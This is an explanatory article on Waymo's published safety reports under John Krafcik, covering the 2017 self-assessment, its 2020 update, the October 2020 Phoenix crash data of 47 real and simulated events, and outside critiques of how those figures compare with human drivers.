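# John Krafcik and Waymo's published safety reports and crash data

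## Krafcik's argument for openness and the 2017 safety report

John Krafcik was chief executive of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, until April 2021. He had run Hyundai's American business before joining in 2015, when Waymo was still a project inside Google. Under him the company went from testing cars with an employee at the wheel to selling rides around Phoenix, Arizona, in cars with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders needed evidence to judge whether those cars were safe, and Waymo held most of it. The company published a report on how it designed and tested its cars in October 2017, and a count of the crashes those cars had been in in October 2020.

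An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving. Waymo used this definition in its application to run cars without test drivers. The company calls its system the Waymo Driver. An automated driving system works within an operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and hours for which its engineers designed it. The domain can be as small as one fixed route on slow streets in daylight and mild weather.

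Waymo's 2017 report was a self-assessment, a much looser account of a company's safety work than a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It ties each claim to evidence so that a critical reader can look for weaknesses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, distinguishes between the two. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists UL 4600, a standard for writing safety cases, among the processes for reducing risk during development, and puts published self-assessments under a separate heading, voluntary mechanisms.

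### What Krafcik said in public

Krafcik argued for openness mainly as a matter of public education. On 9 October 2017 he announced an advertising and information campaign called "Let's Talk Self-Driving" (Korosec, *Google's Waymo Is Putting Up Billboards to Build Trust in Self-Driving Cars*, 2017). Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Safety Council and three Arizona organisations joined it. Krafcik wrote in the announcement that people who saw the cars "often have a lot of questions" and that he found "some confusion, too" among the enthusiasm (In Business Phoenix, *Waymo Launches 'Let's Talk Self Driving' Awareness Campaign in Phoenix*, 2017). In a statement that week, he said he hoped to "grow this conversation into a national dialogue" (The Truth About Cars, *Waymo Drops Comprehensive Self-Driving Safety Assessment, Tries to Educate Public*, 2017).

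On 12 October, three days after the announcement, Waymo released its safety report, and Krafcik wrote to the US transportation secretary, Elaine Chao. He told her that the report reflected "the important lessons learned" from 3.5 million miles of self-driving on public roads and billions of simulated miles over eight years. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is the first company to give a detailed self-driving safety report* (2017) quotes the letter and reports that other executives said they wanted to be more transparent about the company's experience, which they hoped would be good for public understanding and for business.

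By October 2020, Krafcik's idea of openness included letting passengers talk about their rides. Since the summer of 2019, Waymo had given driverless rides to a few hundred "early riders", who had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In *Waymo is Opening Its Fully Driverless Service to the General Public*, a signed post of 8 October, Krafcik (2020) lifted that restriction for users of the public service, who could now bring friends and family and "share their experience with the world". The day before, on a call with reporters, he had described the launch as "a really, really big deal" (Bloomberg News, *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*, 2020). The signed post mentions consultation with federal, state and local authorities and the "thought and care" behind the decision, but gives no safety figures.

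Krafcik's case in these statements is fairly modest. He wanted people to know about the cars, ride in them and talk about them, and he believed that familiarity would bring acceptance. In none of the statements does he argue that outsiders should be able to check the company's safety claims against its data. Waymo came closer to that position in texts he did not sign. Its post introducing the 2017 report tied the technology's benefits to trust from other drivers as well as passengers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, the paper by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues behind the 2020 data release, makes a much more testable promise by committing the company to giving the public "informative and relevant data" on demonstrated safety.

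The information that builds trust in self-driving cars differs from the information needed to check their safety. When Krafcik told the press about a large gain in self-driving safety, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objected that nobody could tell how close the system was to commercial use without details of the testing, such as the conditions in which the cars had driven, according to Stanford CIS's *Google spin-off Waymo sees huge jump in self-driving safety*. It is fair to hold the 2017 report to that standard because most of it is about testing.

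### The federal guidance of September 2017

Waymo wrote its safety report in response to federal guidance on automated driving, which the Department of Transportation and NHTSA issued on 12 September 2017 to replace a year-old policy. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* calls the approach "nonregulatory" and lists 12 priority safety design elements, including the operational design domain, the fallback when something fails, validation methods, cybersecurity and occupant protection in a crash. The agency encouraged each developer to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment explaining to the public how it handles each element.

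Almost nothing about the arrangement was binding. Developers did not have to publish an assessment, or delay testing or deployment until they had. Land Line's *Highway agency revamps self-driving car guidelines* quotes a sentence from the guidance, "Assessments are not subject to federal approval". Snyder and Gardner (2018) reported in *Cue the Crickets* that Chao's department wanted companies to publish the documents rather than file them with NHTSA. The agency also left the content open. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* used crashworthiness to illustrate the kind of "summary information" a company might provide. A company could describe industry best practice, its own best practice or some other method it thought appropriate.

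A developer could therefore fully meet the request without disclosing any test results, which affects how harshly one should judge Waymo for what it left out. Some road safety advocates wanted driverless cars to have to pass explicit tests before going on the road, much as new drivers do. Bills then before Congress would have made self-assessments compulsory, but the assessments stayed voluntary. In *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), its request to renew the paperwork, NHTSA expected four responses, down from 20 in the previous approval.

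### The argument of the 2017 report

Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* runs to 43 pages and covers the 12 federal elements within a scheme of the company's own, "Safety by Design". The central idea is that no single test can show a driverless car to be safe, so engineers must build safety into every component and then test the components separately and together. Waymo divided the work into five areas:

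- Behavioural safety concerns the car's driving decisions, including obedience to traffic rules.
- Functional safety concerns what happens when a part of the system fails.
- Crash safety is the protection of people inside the car, for which Waymo relied largely on the manufacturer's certification of the Chrysler Pacifica minivan under federal standards.
- Operational safety covers the dealings between car and passenger, such as asking the car to pull over.
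- Non-collision safety covers hazards like electric shock or laser exposure, to mechanics and bystanders as well as riders.

Hazard analysis links these areas to the engineering. Waymo's staff first identified situations that could cause harm, then looked for ways to reduce the risk by changing hardware, software or procedures. They used several standard methods, including fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of braking, and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the failure of one part and works forward to its consequences. The results became safety requirements, and tests then had to show that the risks had fallen to "the levels identified in the analyses", though Waymo did not publish those levels.

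The report is more concrete about backup systems. A car with no driver cannot hand over control, so it has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop, by itself. Waymo described a second computer that runs constantly and can stop the car if the first fails, a second braking system, duplicate steering motors with their own power supplies, and independent collision avoidance systems that brake if the main system misses an object. The car's software checks for faults thousands of times a second. An outside engineer can learn a good deal about the design from this, but the report gives no figures on how often a backup was needed or whether it always worked.

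Waymo decided to remove the driver altogether because of an experiment in 2012, when it was still part of Google. The team tested a system that drove in a single freeway lane but needed a person to take over at a moment's notice. Participants trusted the system too much and stopped watching the road carefully enough to take control safely when needed. Waymo called this the "handoff problem" and concluded that it was better to build a system that never asks its passengers to drive. The trial supports the concern about partial automation quite well, although the company did not report the number of participants or any measure of their inattention. It does not show that a car can drive well without human supervision.

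### Simulation, closed course and public road

Most of the report's evidence concerns testing. Waymo tested new software first in simulation, then in a few cars on a private track, and then in cars on a set route on public roads, before releasing it to the whole fleet.

Waymo reported driving 2.5 billion miles in simulation in 2016 alone, compared with 3.5 million miles on public roads over eight years. As many as 25,000 virtual cars drove at a time. The report describes one case, a left turn on a flashing yellow arrow at a junction in Mesa, Arizona, where a car must find a gap in oncoming traffic. Engineers built a virtual copy of the junction and had the software repeat the turn thousands of times. They then varied the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, a technique called fuzzing, and added motorcyclists and joggers. Ron Medford, Waymo's safety director and a former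 senior NHTSA official, told the Los Angeles Times that cars need simulation to gain something like experience, because nobody can program them for everything they might meet.

Waymo used its private track, a 91-acre mock city in California nicknamed Castle, to stage events too rare or dangerous to wait for. Staff jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets at the roadside, and lay on skateboards in the car's path. Waymo built more than 20,000 simulation scenarios from its work there. It also tested on public roads in more than 20 cities across four states, using trained operators, employees who sat at the wheel and could take over.

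Some of the skills Waymo required of its cars came from the Department of Transportation, which recommended 28 "behavioural competencies" that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had first drawn up. These range from keeping a distance behind another car to obeying a bystander who is directing traffic after a crash. Waymo added 19 more, including dealing with school buses, animals and faded lane markings. It also weighted its crash avoidance tests towards the four situations that made up 84% of crashes in NHTSA's data: rear-end collisions, turning or crossing at junctions, running off the road, and changing lanes.

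The report describes Waymo's testing but gives no count of crashes, no failure rate for any component or manoeuvre, and no pass mark for any of the 47 competencies. Waymo wrote that it tested unprotected left turns in hundreds of variations, but did not disclose how many the software got wrong or how many it was allowed to get wrong. The value of the simulated miles also depends on how closely the virtual drivers behave like real ones. Waymo wrote that it used road and track driving to validate the simulator, but published no measure of how closely the simulator matched that driving. An endnote on collisions states only that the company reports them as state law requires.

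Waymo wrote in the report that it would evaluate the whole system before permitting driverless operation on public roads. Less than four weeks later, at the Web Summit conference, Krafcik showed a video of minivans driving around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel (Butzel, *Waymo Becomes the First to Start Testing Level 4 Vehicles*, 2017). The company had evidently judged its system ready, but the report did not include the results an outsider would have needed to reach or dispute that judgement.

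### How readers received it

Early press coverage gave Waymo credit for going first. The Los Angeles Times called the report the most detailed account yet of how any company prepared its vehicles for the road. The Truth About Cars thought the openness would serve Waymo well, but noted that the company was following "a very specific marketing path" and planting the idea that it was more careful than its rivals, "whether or not that is the case". HackerNoon's *Is Waymo's driverless car safe* called the report "clearly a marketing document", but found many interesting items in it, and as many new questions as answers. It also noted that the report's sections closely matched those a Senate bill would have required, which suggests that Waymo was writing for legislators as well as riders.

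Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, made the sharpest complaint, directed mostly at the regulator. By 4 January 2018, nearly four months after the guidance appeared, Waymo was still the only developer to have published an assessment. The group took this as proof that voluntary standards had failed. John Simpson, who ran its technology project, said in Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment", but added that "at least they've done something". After two more companies published assessments, Simpson called all three "slick marketing brochures" and blamed the lack of any real standard for what an assessment should contain.

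Simpson drew a comparison with California, which required companies testing there to report each crash within 10 days and to file a yearly account of disengagements, the moments when automated driving is switched off. Those filings had their own faults, but they were mandatory and contained numbers. They did not cover Arizona, where Waymo was carrying its passengers.

"Marketing" is a reasonable description of the report's purpose but slightly unfair to its contents. The lists of competencies and crash scenarios, the account of the backups and the admission about the 2012 trial gave outsiders information that other developers had not yet put into a self-assessment. Simpson was still right on the main point, because a company with a poor safety record could have published much the same document.

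### The September 2020 update and the 94% figure

Waymo reissued the report in September 2020, a month before the public launch in Phoenix (Waymo, 2020). Its cars had by then driven more than 20 million miles on roads and 15 billion in simulation. The company now reported giving between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week in early 2020, of which 5–10%, or between 50 and 200, were driverless. A new section dealt with tiredness and boredom among trained operators, a problem similar to the one from 2012. Operators took a reaction test when they arrived at work, cameras and alarms responded if they closed their eyes or looked away, and small tasks kept them alert during the drive. The report still gave no crash count. Some of the old text remained alongside the new, so the report gives the size of the Castle track as 91 acres on one page and 113 on another.

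One of the most prominent claims in Waymo's 2017 report was that 94% of crashes involve human error. Krafcik used the same figure in his campaign announcement to promise "a driver that never gets drunk, tired, or distracted", in the version that survives as Waymo's *Let's Talk Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The report's 2020 text omits the figure, but the endnote for it remains.

The 94% figure comes from an NHTSA survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events, and in 94% of cases they assigned that reason to a driver. NHTSA cautioned that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. If a driver misjudges a badly marked bend in the rain, the crash counts toward the 94% even if the poor markings contributed to it. The wording "involve human error" is therefore defensible,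 as long as readers don't take it to mean that the crashes would not have happened without a human driver.

Waymo's use of the figure invited that reading. An automated driving system may avoid drunkenness and fatigue and still make mistakes that a person would not. It also shares the road with human drivers, who will still run red lights and hit the car in front. Schwall and colleagues warned in October 2020 that statistics like the 94% figure may inflate expectations of the immediate benefits. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) later reported 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, a large reduction but well short of 94%. The only way to learn how much safer the cars were was to count their crashes, and in September 2020 Waymo had not yet published that count.

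## The October 2020 release: what Waymo counted and what it found

Waymo published its crash count in a paper on 30 October 2020, three weeks after Krafcik opened the driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public. Five employees led by Matthew Schwall, the company's head of field safety, wrote the paper. They counted every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, however slight, over 6.1 million miles of automated driving. They added contacts they estimated would have happened if a trained operator had not taken over. The total was 47 events, 18 actual and 29 simulated, and they expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

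### The circumstances of the release

No federal rule required Waymo to publish any of this. The company had never before disclosed its mileage and crashes in Phoenix, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Pulls Back the Curtain On 6.1 Million Miles of Self-Driving Car*. Schwall told reporters that the release was "a major milestone, we think, in transparency" and that Waymo wanted to "kickstart a renewed industry dialogue" about how to assess safety. Waymo published a companion paper on its safety methods the same day. In its announcement, *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, the company noted that no recognised framework yet existed for judging the relative safety of self-driving cars, and said it hoped other developers would become more open too.

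The Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove* pointed out that the release also came days before a national election that could have brought much tougher regulation. George Ivanov, who ran Waymo's international policy and government affairs, told reporters that the question for the company was how strong the opposition would be, "versus how enabling the legislative or regulatory approaches might be". With new rules possible, Waymo had an obvious interest in showing regulators what kind of evidence it could supply. It hoped that its data would help companies and regulators devise common safety standards, Lee (2020) reported for Reuters.

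Schwall declined to tell reporters whether Waymo would publish such figures regularly, although the paper said its most significant long-term contribution would probably be the example it set. Publishing every year would prevent a company from releasing figures only when they are good.

### Which miles Waymo counted

Waymo drove almost all of the 6.1 million miles between January and December 2019, with trained operators at the wheel. It drove another 65,000 driverless miles, about 1% of the total, between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars were Chrysler Pacifica minivans working in the East Valley, the south-eastern part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. They ran day and night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. The service area covered 100 square miles, and Waymo kept its driverless cars to about half of it, according to Silicon UK's *Waymo Publishes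 Safety Data On Self-Driving Cars*.

Waymo equated the distance to more than 500 years of driving by an average licensed American. That was a lot of driving for one company to document in such detail in 2020, but Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's data covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026.

For driving with operators, Schwall and colleagues used a full calendar year so that seasonal changes in traffic would not distort the results. They left out 2020 because the pandemic had made traffic around Phoenix unrepresentative. For driverless operation, they extended the period to the end of September 2020 to include the only collision that had happened in that mode. This made Waymo's record look slightly worse, which is some evidence of their candour. But the driverless rate of one crash per 65,000 miles is not meaningful, because they chose the end date to include the crash.

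As VentureBeat noted on the day of its release, the paper leaves out Waymo's driving in other cities and the earlier crashes of its Phoenix ride service, which had opened in 2018. Phoenix New Times later pointed out that it also leaves out a crash on 8 October 2020, the day of the public launch. A Waymo minivan in automated mode braked for no apparent reason on Chandler Boulevard and a pickup truck ran into it, according to police reports cited in The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021). The paper's cut-off date is enough to explain the omission. The paper already included 14 real crashes in which someone hit a Waymo car from behind, so one more would have made little difference to its findings.

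### How Waymo simulated the crashes that did not happen

When an operator takes over, nobody can observe what the software would have done next. It might have braked just as the operator did, or it might have hit something. Waymo estimated the missing outcome by counterfactual simulation, a computer replay of the event without the takeover. The procedure has up to four steps:

1. Engineers restart the driving software in a simulator from the moment of takeover. They supply the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, together with the recorded sensor data, and the software drives the simulated car for a few seconds.
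2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it does not, they record no contact.
3. If the two do overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movement with a predicted one, because that person might have reacted differently to a car that behaved differently.
4. They compare the two paths again. If the paths still meet, they estimate the severity of the crash from the object struck, the speed of impact and the angle, using methods they developed from national crash databases.

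Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with a hypothetical case. A Waymo car with another car behind it detects a pedestrian near a crossing and starts to slow down. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the Waymo, and the recorded car behind appears to hit it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the engineers use a model of human collision avoidance to add braking after a realistic delay, then check whether it comes soon enough to prevent the collision.

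The model assumes that people react when events depart from what they expected, and it limits how hard they can brake or steer. Waymo calibrated it with data on collisions and near-collisions in everyday driving, and built separate versions for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. For the published results, the model gave one fixed response to each situation. Real people's responses vary much more, since one driver may be watching the road while another is looking at a phone. Waymo acknowledged that some of the simulated crashes might never have happened, and that some events with no simulated contact might have ended in a crash. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the 29 simulated events or check the remaining takeovers for missed collisions.

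Waymo ran each replay with the software version that was in the car at the time, so the results describe the software of 2019. Using the latest version would have made the system look better than it was, because engineers had already used these same takeovers to improve it. The simulations also stop at the first impact and leave out any later collisions. Schwall and colleagues defended this with police data from the area. In 99% of crashes between vehicles, and 95% of fatal ones, the first collision was either the only one or at least as severe as any that followed.

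More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The 29 simulated events are far more useful than this percentage for judging safety, because Waymo counted every occasion on which automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of these had anything to do with safety. The percentage allows a rough calculation that the paper does not make. If 29 events were fewer than 0.1% of all disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one for every 210 miles on average.

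### The 47 events by type and severity

Waymo graded each event on the ISO 26262 severity scale, which runs from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (critical injuries possible). An S1 event carries at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. Waymo's staff estimated the grades from the change in each vehicle's speed and the direction of the force. They also split S1 events by whether an airbag went off, or would have gone off, in any vehicle.

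Each cell in the table gives the number of actual events, then the number of simulated ones. The last column gives each type's share of police-reported crashes among human drivers on urban roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph.

| Type of crash | S0 | S1, no airbag | S1, airbag | Total | Share of human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road departure, fixed object or rollover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
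| Waymo car strikes pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist strikes Waymo car | 1 + 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 2 | under 0.5% |
| Reversing | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 1% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 + 8 | 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 + 9 | 11% |
| Head-on or opposite-direction sideswipe | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 5% |
| Rear-end | 11 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 14 + 2 | 34% |
| Angled (crossing or turning) | 0 + 4 | 0 + 6 | 1 + 4 | 1 + 14 | 27% |
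| All events | 14 + 16 | 1 + 8 | 3 + 5 | 18 + 29 | 100% |

Thirty events fell into S0 and 17 into S1, with none in S2 or S3. Eight involved actual or expected airbag deployment, and three of these events actually happened. In a later Waymo paper, Scanlon (2021) confirmed that the cars had no high-severity collisions, meaning those with a 10% or higher risk of serious injury to anyone involved, in the 6.1 million miles. The paper added that human drivers would probably have had few over that distance.

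Waymo's cars touched something 20 times, two more than the number of "actual" events. In two of these contacts, the operator had taken over before the impact, and simulation showed that the crash would have been moderately worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues therefore recorded both at their simulated severity and moved them to the simulated column. This makes sense for judging the software, since it stops a skilled operator from improving the software's score, but it is less useful for knowing how often the cars were in real contacts. Lee's report for Reuters gave one incident per 339,000 miles, based on the 18 "actual" events. Counting all 20 contacts gives one per 305,000 miles.

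The real and simulated events also differed in kind. Most of the real ones were rear-end crashes, which an operator can do little to prevent when another driver fails to stop. Nearly half of the simulated ones were angled crashes, in which an attentive operator has a chance to see the other car coming and react. Counting only the real contacts would therefore hide the software's harder problem, which was junctions and driveways.

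### Three of the most severe crashes

The one crash in driverless operation, which the paper labels Event B, happened in September 2020. The Waymo car was travelling straight and slowing gradually when another vehicle hit it from behind. The impact set off the other vehicle's airbags. In seven other cases in the dataset, someone hit a Waymo car that had stopped or was slowing for traffic or a signal, mostly at a relative speed below 6 mph. Event B is the only one of the 47 events in which nobody on board could have taken over. Its record doesn't rely on simulation, but one rear-end crash shows little about how the software handles harder situations on its own.

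Event A is a simulated head-on crash. Late at night, a Waymo car with an operator on board met a vehicle coming the wrong way in its lane. In the simulation, the software detected the vehicle and braked fully to a stop, and the other vehicle then hit the Waymo at 29 mph. This is the one severe case in which Waymo assumed that the other driver would not react at all, because the circumstances suggested that the driver was heavily impaired or tired. The assumption seems reasonable, and it makes the result worse for Waymo than assuming an alert driver would have.

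No head-on crash actually happened, and Schwall and colleagues do not explain how the two vehicles avoided it. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, suggested in Brad Ideas' *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* that the operator may have swerved in a way the software would not, or the oncoming driver may have turned away in time. If the operator swerved, the software lacked a manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash, and stopping in the lane was the wrong response. But the car might have been safe without the operator if the other driver turned away.

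Schwall and colleagues rated Event H the most severe, close to the boundary between S1 and S2. At a junction with traffic lights, an oncoming vehicle without the right of way turned left across the Waymo car's path. Discover's *Waymo Reveals Every Collision Involving Its Self-Driving Cars in Phoenix* (2020) reports that the Waymo car was travelling at 41 mph, within the speed limit, and that the operator prevented the crash. In the simulation, the software started braking just before the car entered the junction and slowed it by only 12 mph before the impact. The operator evidently did something earlier or better, but Schwall and colleagues do not describe what. That detail would have been useful, since left turns across oncoming traffic are a routine hazard on this kind of road.

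The other five events with airbags were similar. Two of them really happened. In one, a driver doing 57 mph in a 35 mph zone hit a Waymo car from behind. In the other, a driver ran a red light at 36 mph and hit the side of a Waymo car, setting off its side airbags. The remaining three were simulated. In one, an articulated lorry ignored a stop sign, and in the other two, vehicles pulled out of commercial driveways that the Waymo car could not see into. The Waymo car slowed by 23 mph and began to swerve before one of the driveway collisions, but had too little time to slow down much before the other.

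### Crashes that were absent, and the errors of others

In the 47 events, no Waymo car left the road, rolled over, hit a fixed object, or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. These types of crash make up about 60% of fatal crashes among human drivers on comparable urban roads, both nationally and in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix.

Human drivers leave the road, roll over or hit a fixed object in about 20% of their police-reported crashes. At that rate, about nine of Waymo's 47 events would have been of this kind, so its count of zero is fairly good evidence that the software steered reliably on these streets. Cars strike a pedestrian or cyclist in only 2% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, though in a third of the fatal ones. At 2%, about one such event would be expected among the 47, so its absence could easily be luck. Both estimates are rough because Waymo counted slight touches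 that no driver would report to the police.

Three pedestrians or cyclists came into contact with a Waymo car, one in reality and two in simulation. In each case, the car had slowed and stopped before the person touched its right side at low speed. Schwall and colleagues thought the cars may have stopped in a way the person did not expect, and saw this as a reason to make the cars' driving more predictable.

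In 15 of the 16 rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car. In the remaining one, which was simulated, the Waymo car touched the other vehicle at 1 mph after its driver swerved in front and braked hard for no visible reason. The authors thought this was probably deliberate. Human drivers as a group run into others as often as others run into them, so the imbalance is good evidence that the software kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It doesn't show whether the Waymo cars' own braking helped cause some of the other 15 crashes, as residents had complained to Reuters. Schwall told reporters that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often than they hit the average car in the area, but the paper doesn't give the rates needed to check this.

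Schwall and colleagues concluded that other road users had broken a rule or driven badly in "nearly all" of the events, including all eight with airbags. Schwall went further on the press call, where, according to the Daily Herald, he attributed errors or violations to others in all 47. The careful wording in the paper is the better guide. In at least seven events a manoeuvre by the Waymo car was part of the conflict, even where the other driver was also at fault:

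- In four, the car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on, and turned across a vehicle that was trying to pass it on the right.
- In two, it moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane. One of those vehicles was going more than 30 mph over the limit, and the other had entered a turning lane too early.
- In one, it braked almost to a stop halfway through a left turn, and the vehicle behind, which was following too closely, hit it at an estimated 16 mph.

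All seven were simulated. Across the 29 simulated events, the operators prevented 27 contacts and made the other two milder. Schwall and colleagues cautioned that these operators had advantages over ordinary drivers, since Waymo chose people with good records, trained them in defensive driving, and gave them no task except watching the road and the car. The comparison is still a fair test of how much the software could improve, because a well-trained person in the same car, with the same view of the road, usually avoided a collision even though other people's mistakes contributed to most of these near-crashes.

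## What outside readers made of the 2020 data

Schwall and colleagues invited other safety researchers to review the events and mileages and reach their own findings. Two detailed responses appeared on the day of the release. Brad Templeton, writing for Forbes and on Brad Ideas, called the record "superhuman" and urged Waymo to expand at once. VentureBeat doubted that the figures would satisfy critics who wanted standard safety measures for the whole industry.

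Templeton knew the subject well but was not neutral. He had taken the project's safety-driver training eight years earlier. When a commenter asked how much Waymo and Google stock he held, he acknowledged a potential interest, declined to give a figure, and said it was too small to affect his opinion. Readers can check most of his arithmetic, and some of it is wrong.

### Were there enough miles?

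Forty-seven events in 6.1 million miles is one per 130,000 miles. Chance affects the count, so if contacts happen independently and at a steady rate, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one per 98,000 miles to one per 177,000 (a 95% confidence interval). For the eight events involving airbag deployment, the interval runs from one per 390,000 miles to one per 1.8 million, which is too wide to be of much use.

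Waymo recorded no severe crashes, real or simulated, in 6.1 million miles, but the true rate could still have been as high as about one per 2 million miles, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *r* crashes per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of miles.

Deaths are much rarer than that. Templeton put the rate for human drivers at about one fatality per 80 million miles. A car ten times as deadly would still have had a 47% chance of covering 6.1 million miles without killing anyone. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than human drivers, Waymo would have needed about 240 million miles without a death.

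Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, had studied this problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). VentureBeat noted that RAND's estimates ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The result of the calculation above falls at the low end. Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because researchers need data on enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart.

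For the 65,000 driverless miles, the same calculation gives an upper bound of one severe crash per 22,000 miles, a distance the average American drives in less than two years. On their own, those miles provide almost no evidence about serious injury.

Schwall and colleagues at Waymo conceded that 6.1 million miles could not support "meaningful conclusions" about the frequency of S2 or S3 crashes, though it was enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often minor ones happen. For severe crashes, the company relied on simulated and closed-course tests. It also argued that the geometry of a minor collision can give some indication of the risk of a worse one.

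Templeton accepted that the data could not establish the fatality rate, but thought proof was the wrong standard. He argued that society licenses teenagers after a half-hour test, and that a small fleet limits the harm while evidence builds up. That is a good argument for starting small, which Waymo was doing, but his estimate of the harm from delay is much weaker. He calculated that if Waymo eventually carried 10% of American trips, each month's delay would mean more than 250 additional deaths. A tenth of the country's 40,000 annual road deaths is about 330 a month, so he was assuming that the cars would prevent at least three-quarters of them, which nobody could infer from 6.1 million miles of driving.

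### Which human drivers are the right comparison?

Police records are the easiest source of human crash rates, but comparing them with Waymo's 47 events would be badly misleading. Waymo counted contacts that drivers seldom report to anyone, including touches at less than 2 mph and even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Templeton estimates that good drivers would have about 12 police-reported crashes in 6.1 million miles, so the comparison would make Waymo's cars look four times worse than people.

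Schwall and colleagues cited an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes causing only property damage go unreported. That estimate excludes contacts that cause no damage. IIHS later found a similar gap for automated cars, judging only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough for a police report.

A fairer comparison comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit volunteers' own cars with cameras and sensors to record what happens. One American study followed more than 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) cites an estimate from that study of 20.2 crashes of every kind per million miles, adjusted for drivers' ages. At that rate, there would be about 123 crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Templeton's estimate for a good driver was 40 to 60.

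The verdict depends on the benchmark, because Waymo's 47 events are well under half of 123 but within Templeton's range. Templeton allowed that contacts might be only a half or a third as common in suburban Phoenix as in tougher places, and thought the record would still be impressive. But if they are a third as common, the benchmark of 123 falls to 41, slightly fewer than Waymo had.

His claim of superhuman safety therefore depends largely on severity and fault. On severity, he gave each of the 17 S1 events a 10% chance of injury and concluded that they implied fewer than two injuries, compared with about six for human drivers. But S1 means a chance of at least 10%, so his method gives a minimum of 1.7 injuries and no maximum. His figure for human drivers also seems to count injured people, although he described it as a number of crashes.

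Waymo was more careful. Schwall and colleagues wrote that Waymo's rates compared favourably with naturalistic studies, but that such comparisons are "very challenging to perform validly" because roads and traffic differ and simulation has limits. According to the Daily Herald, the company warned on the press call against comparing its record with general accident rates. Waymo did not publish its own comparison, so readers could not see how favourable it was. At most, one can reasonably conclude that the software had no more contacts than human drivers on similar roads, and possibly fewer.

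### Does being blameless make a car safe?

Templeton gave a lot of weight to the fact that other people's mistakes contributed to nearly all the events. He argued that 47 contacts would be slightly better than the human record even if Waymo had been at fault in half of them. He also saw a weakness in relying on fault, because good drivers often prevent crashes that someone else would have caused. Waymo's operators did so in 27 of the 29 simulated events.

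Schwall and colleagues accepted that fault and avoidability are different. They noted that right of way does not determine whether a crash was avoidable, and that yielding may be safer even when the car is entitled to go. They replied that training, strict phone rules and constant monitoring for drowsiness should make the operators better than an ordinary driver at avoiding crashes. Templeton agreed that matching the operators was a worthwhile goal, but thought it too high a standard for a first version. His objection seems fair when deciding whether to launch a service, but it leaves open whether an ordinary attentive driver would also have avoided some of these crashes, and the paper has no evidence on that.

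A car's driving can also make a crash more likely even when the car is not legally at fault. Templeton suspected that some of the 15 drivers who rear-ended a Waymo car would not have hit a more assertive human driver. Commenters quoted in InfoQ's *Waymo Publishes Autonomous Vehicle Safety Report* thought the cars' strict obedience to traffic rules might be to blame. Waymo replied that it had looked for this effect and did not believe it was causing a significant number of crashes.

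Goodall's benchmarks allow a rough check of the Phoenix release, which he did not study. He compared human drivers with automated cars in California, where companies had to report every crash. The table shows how often another vehicle hit a car from behind, per million miles. The Phoenix row comes from the 15 events in Waymo's paper, one of them simulated. The California figure for stopped cars comes from Goodall's finding that Waymo's car was stopped in 37 of its 47 rear-end hits there.

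| Cars and setting | All rear-end hits | Hits while stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Waymo, California | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Waymo, Phoenix | 2.5 | 1.3 |

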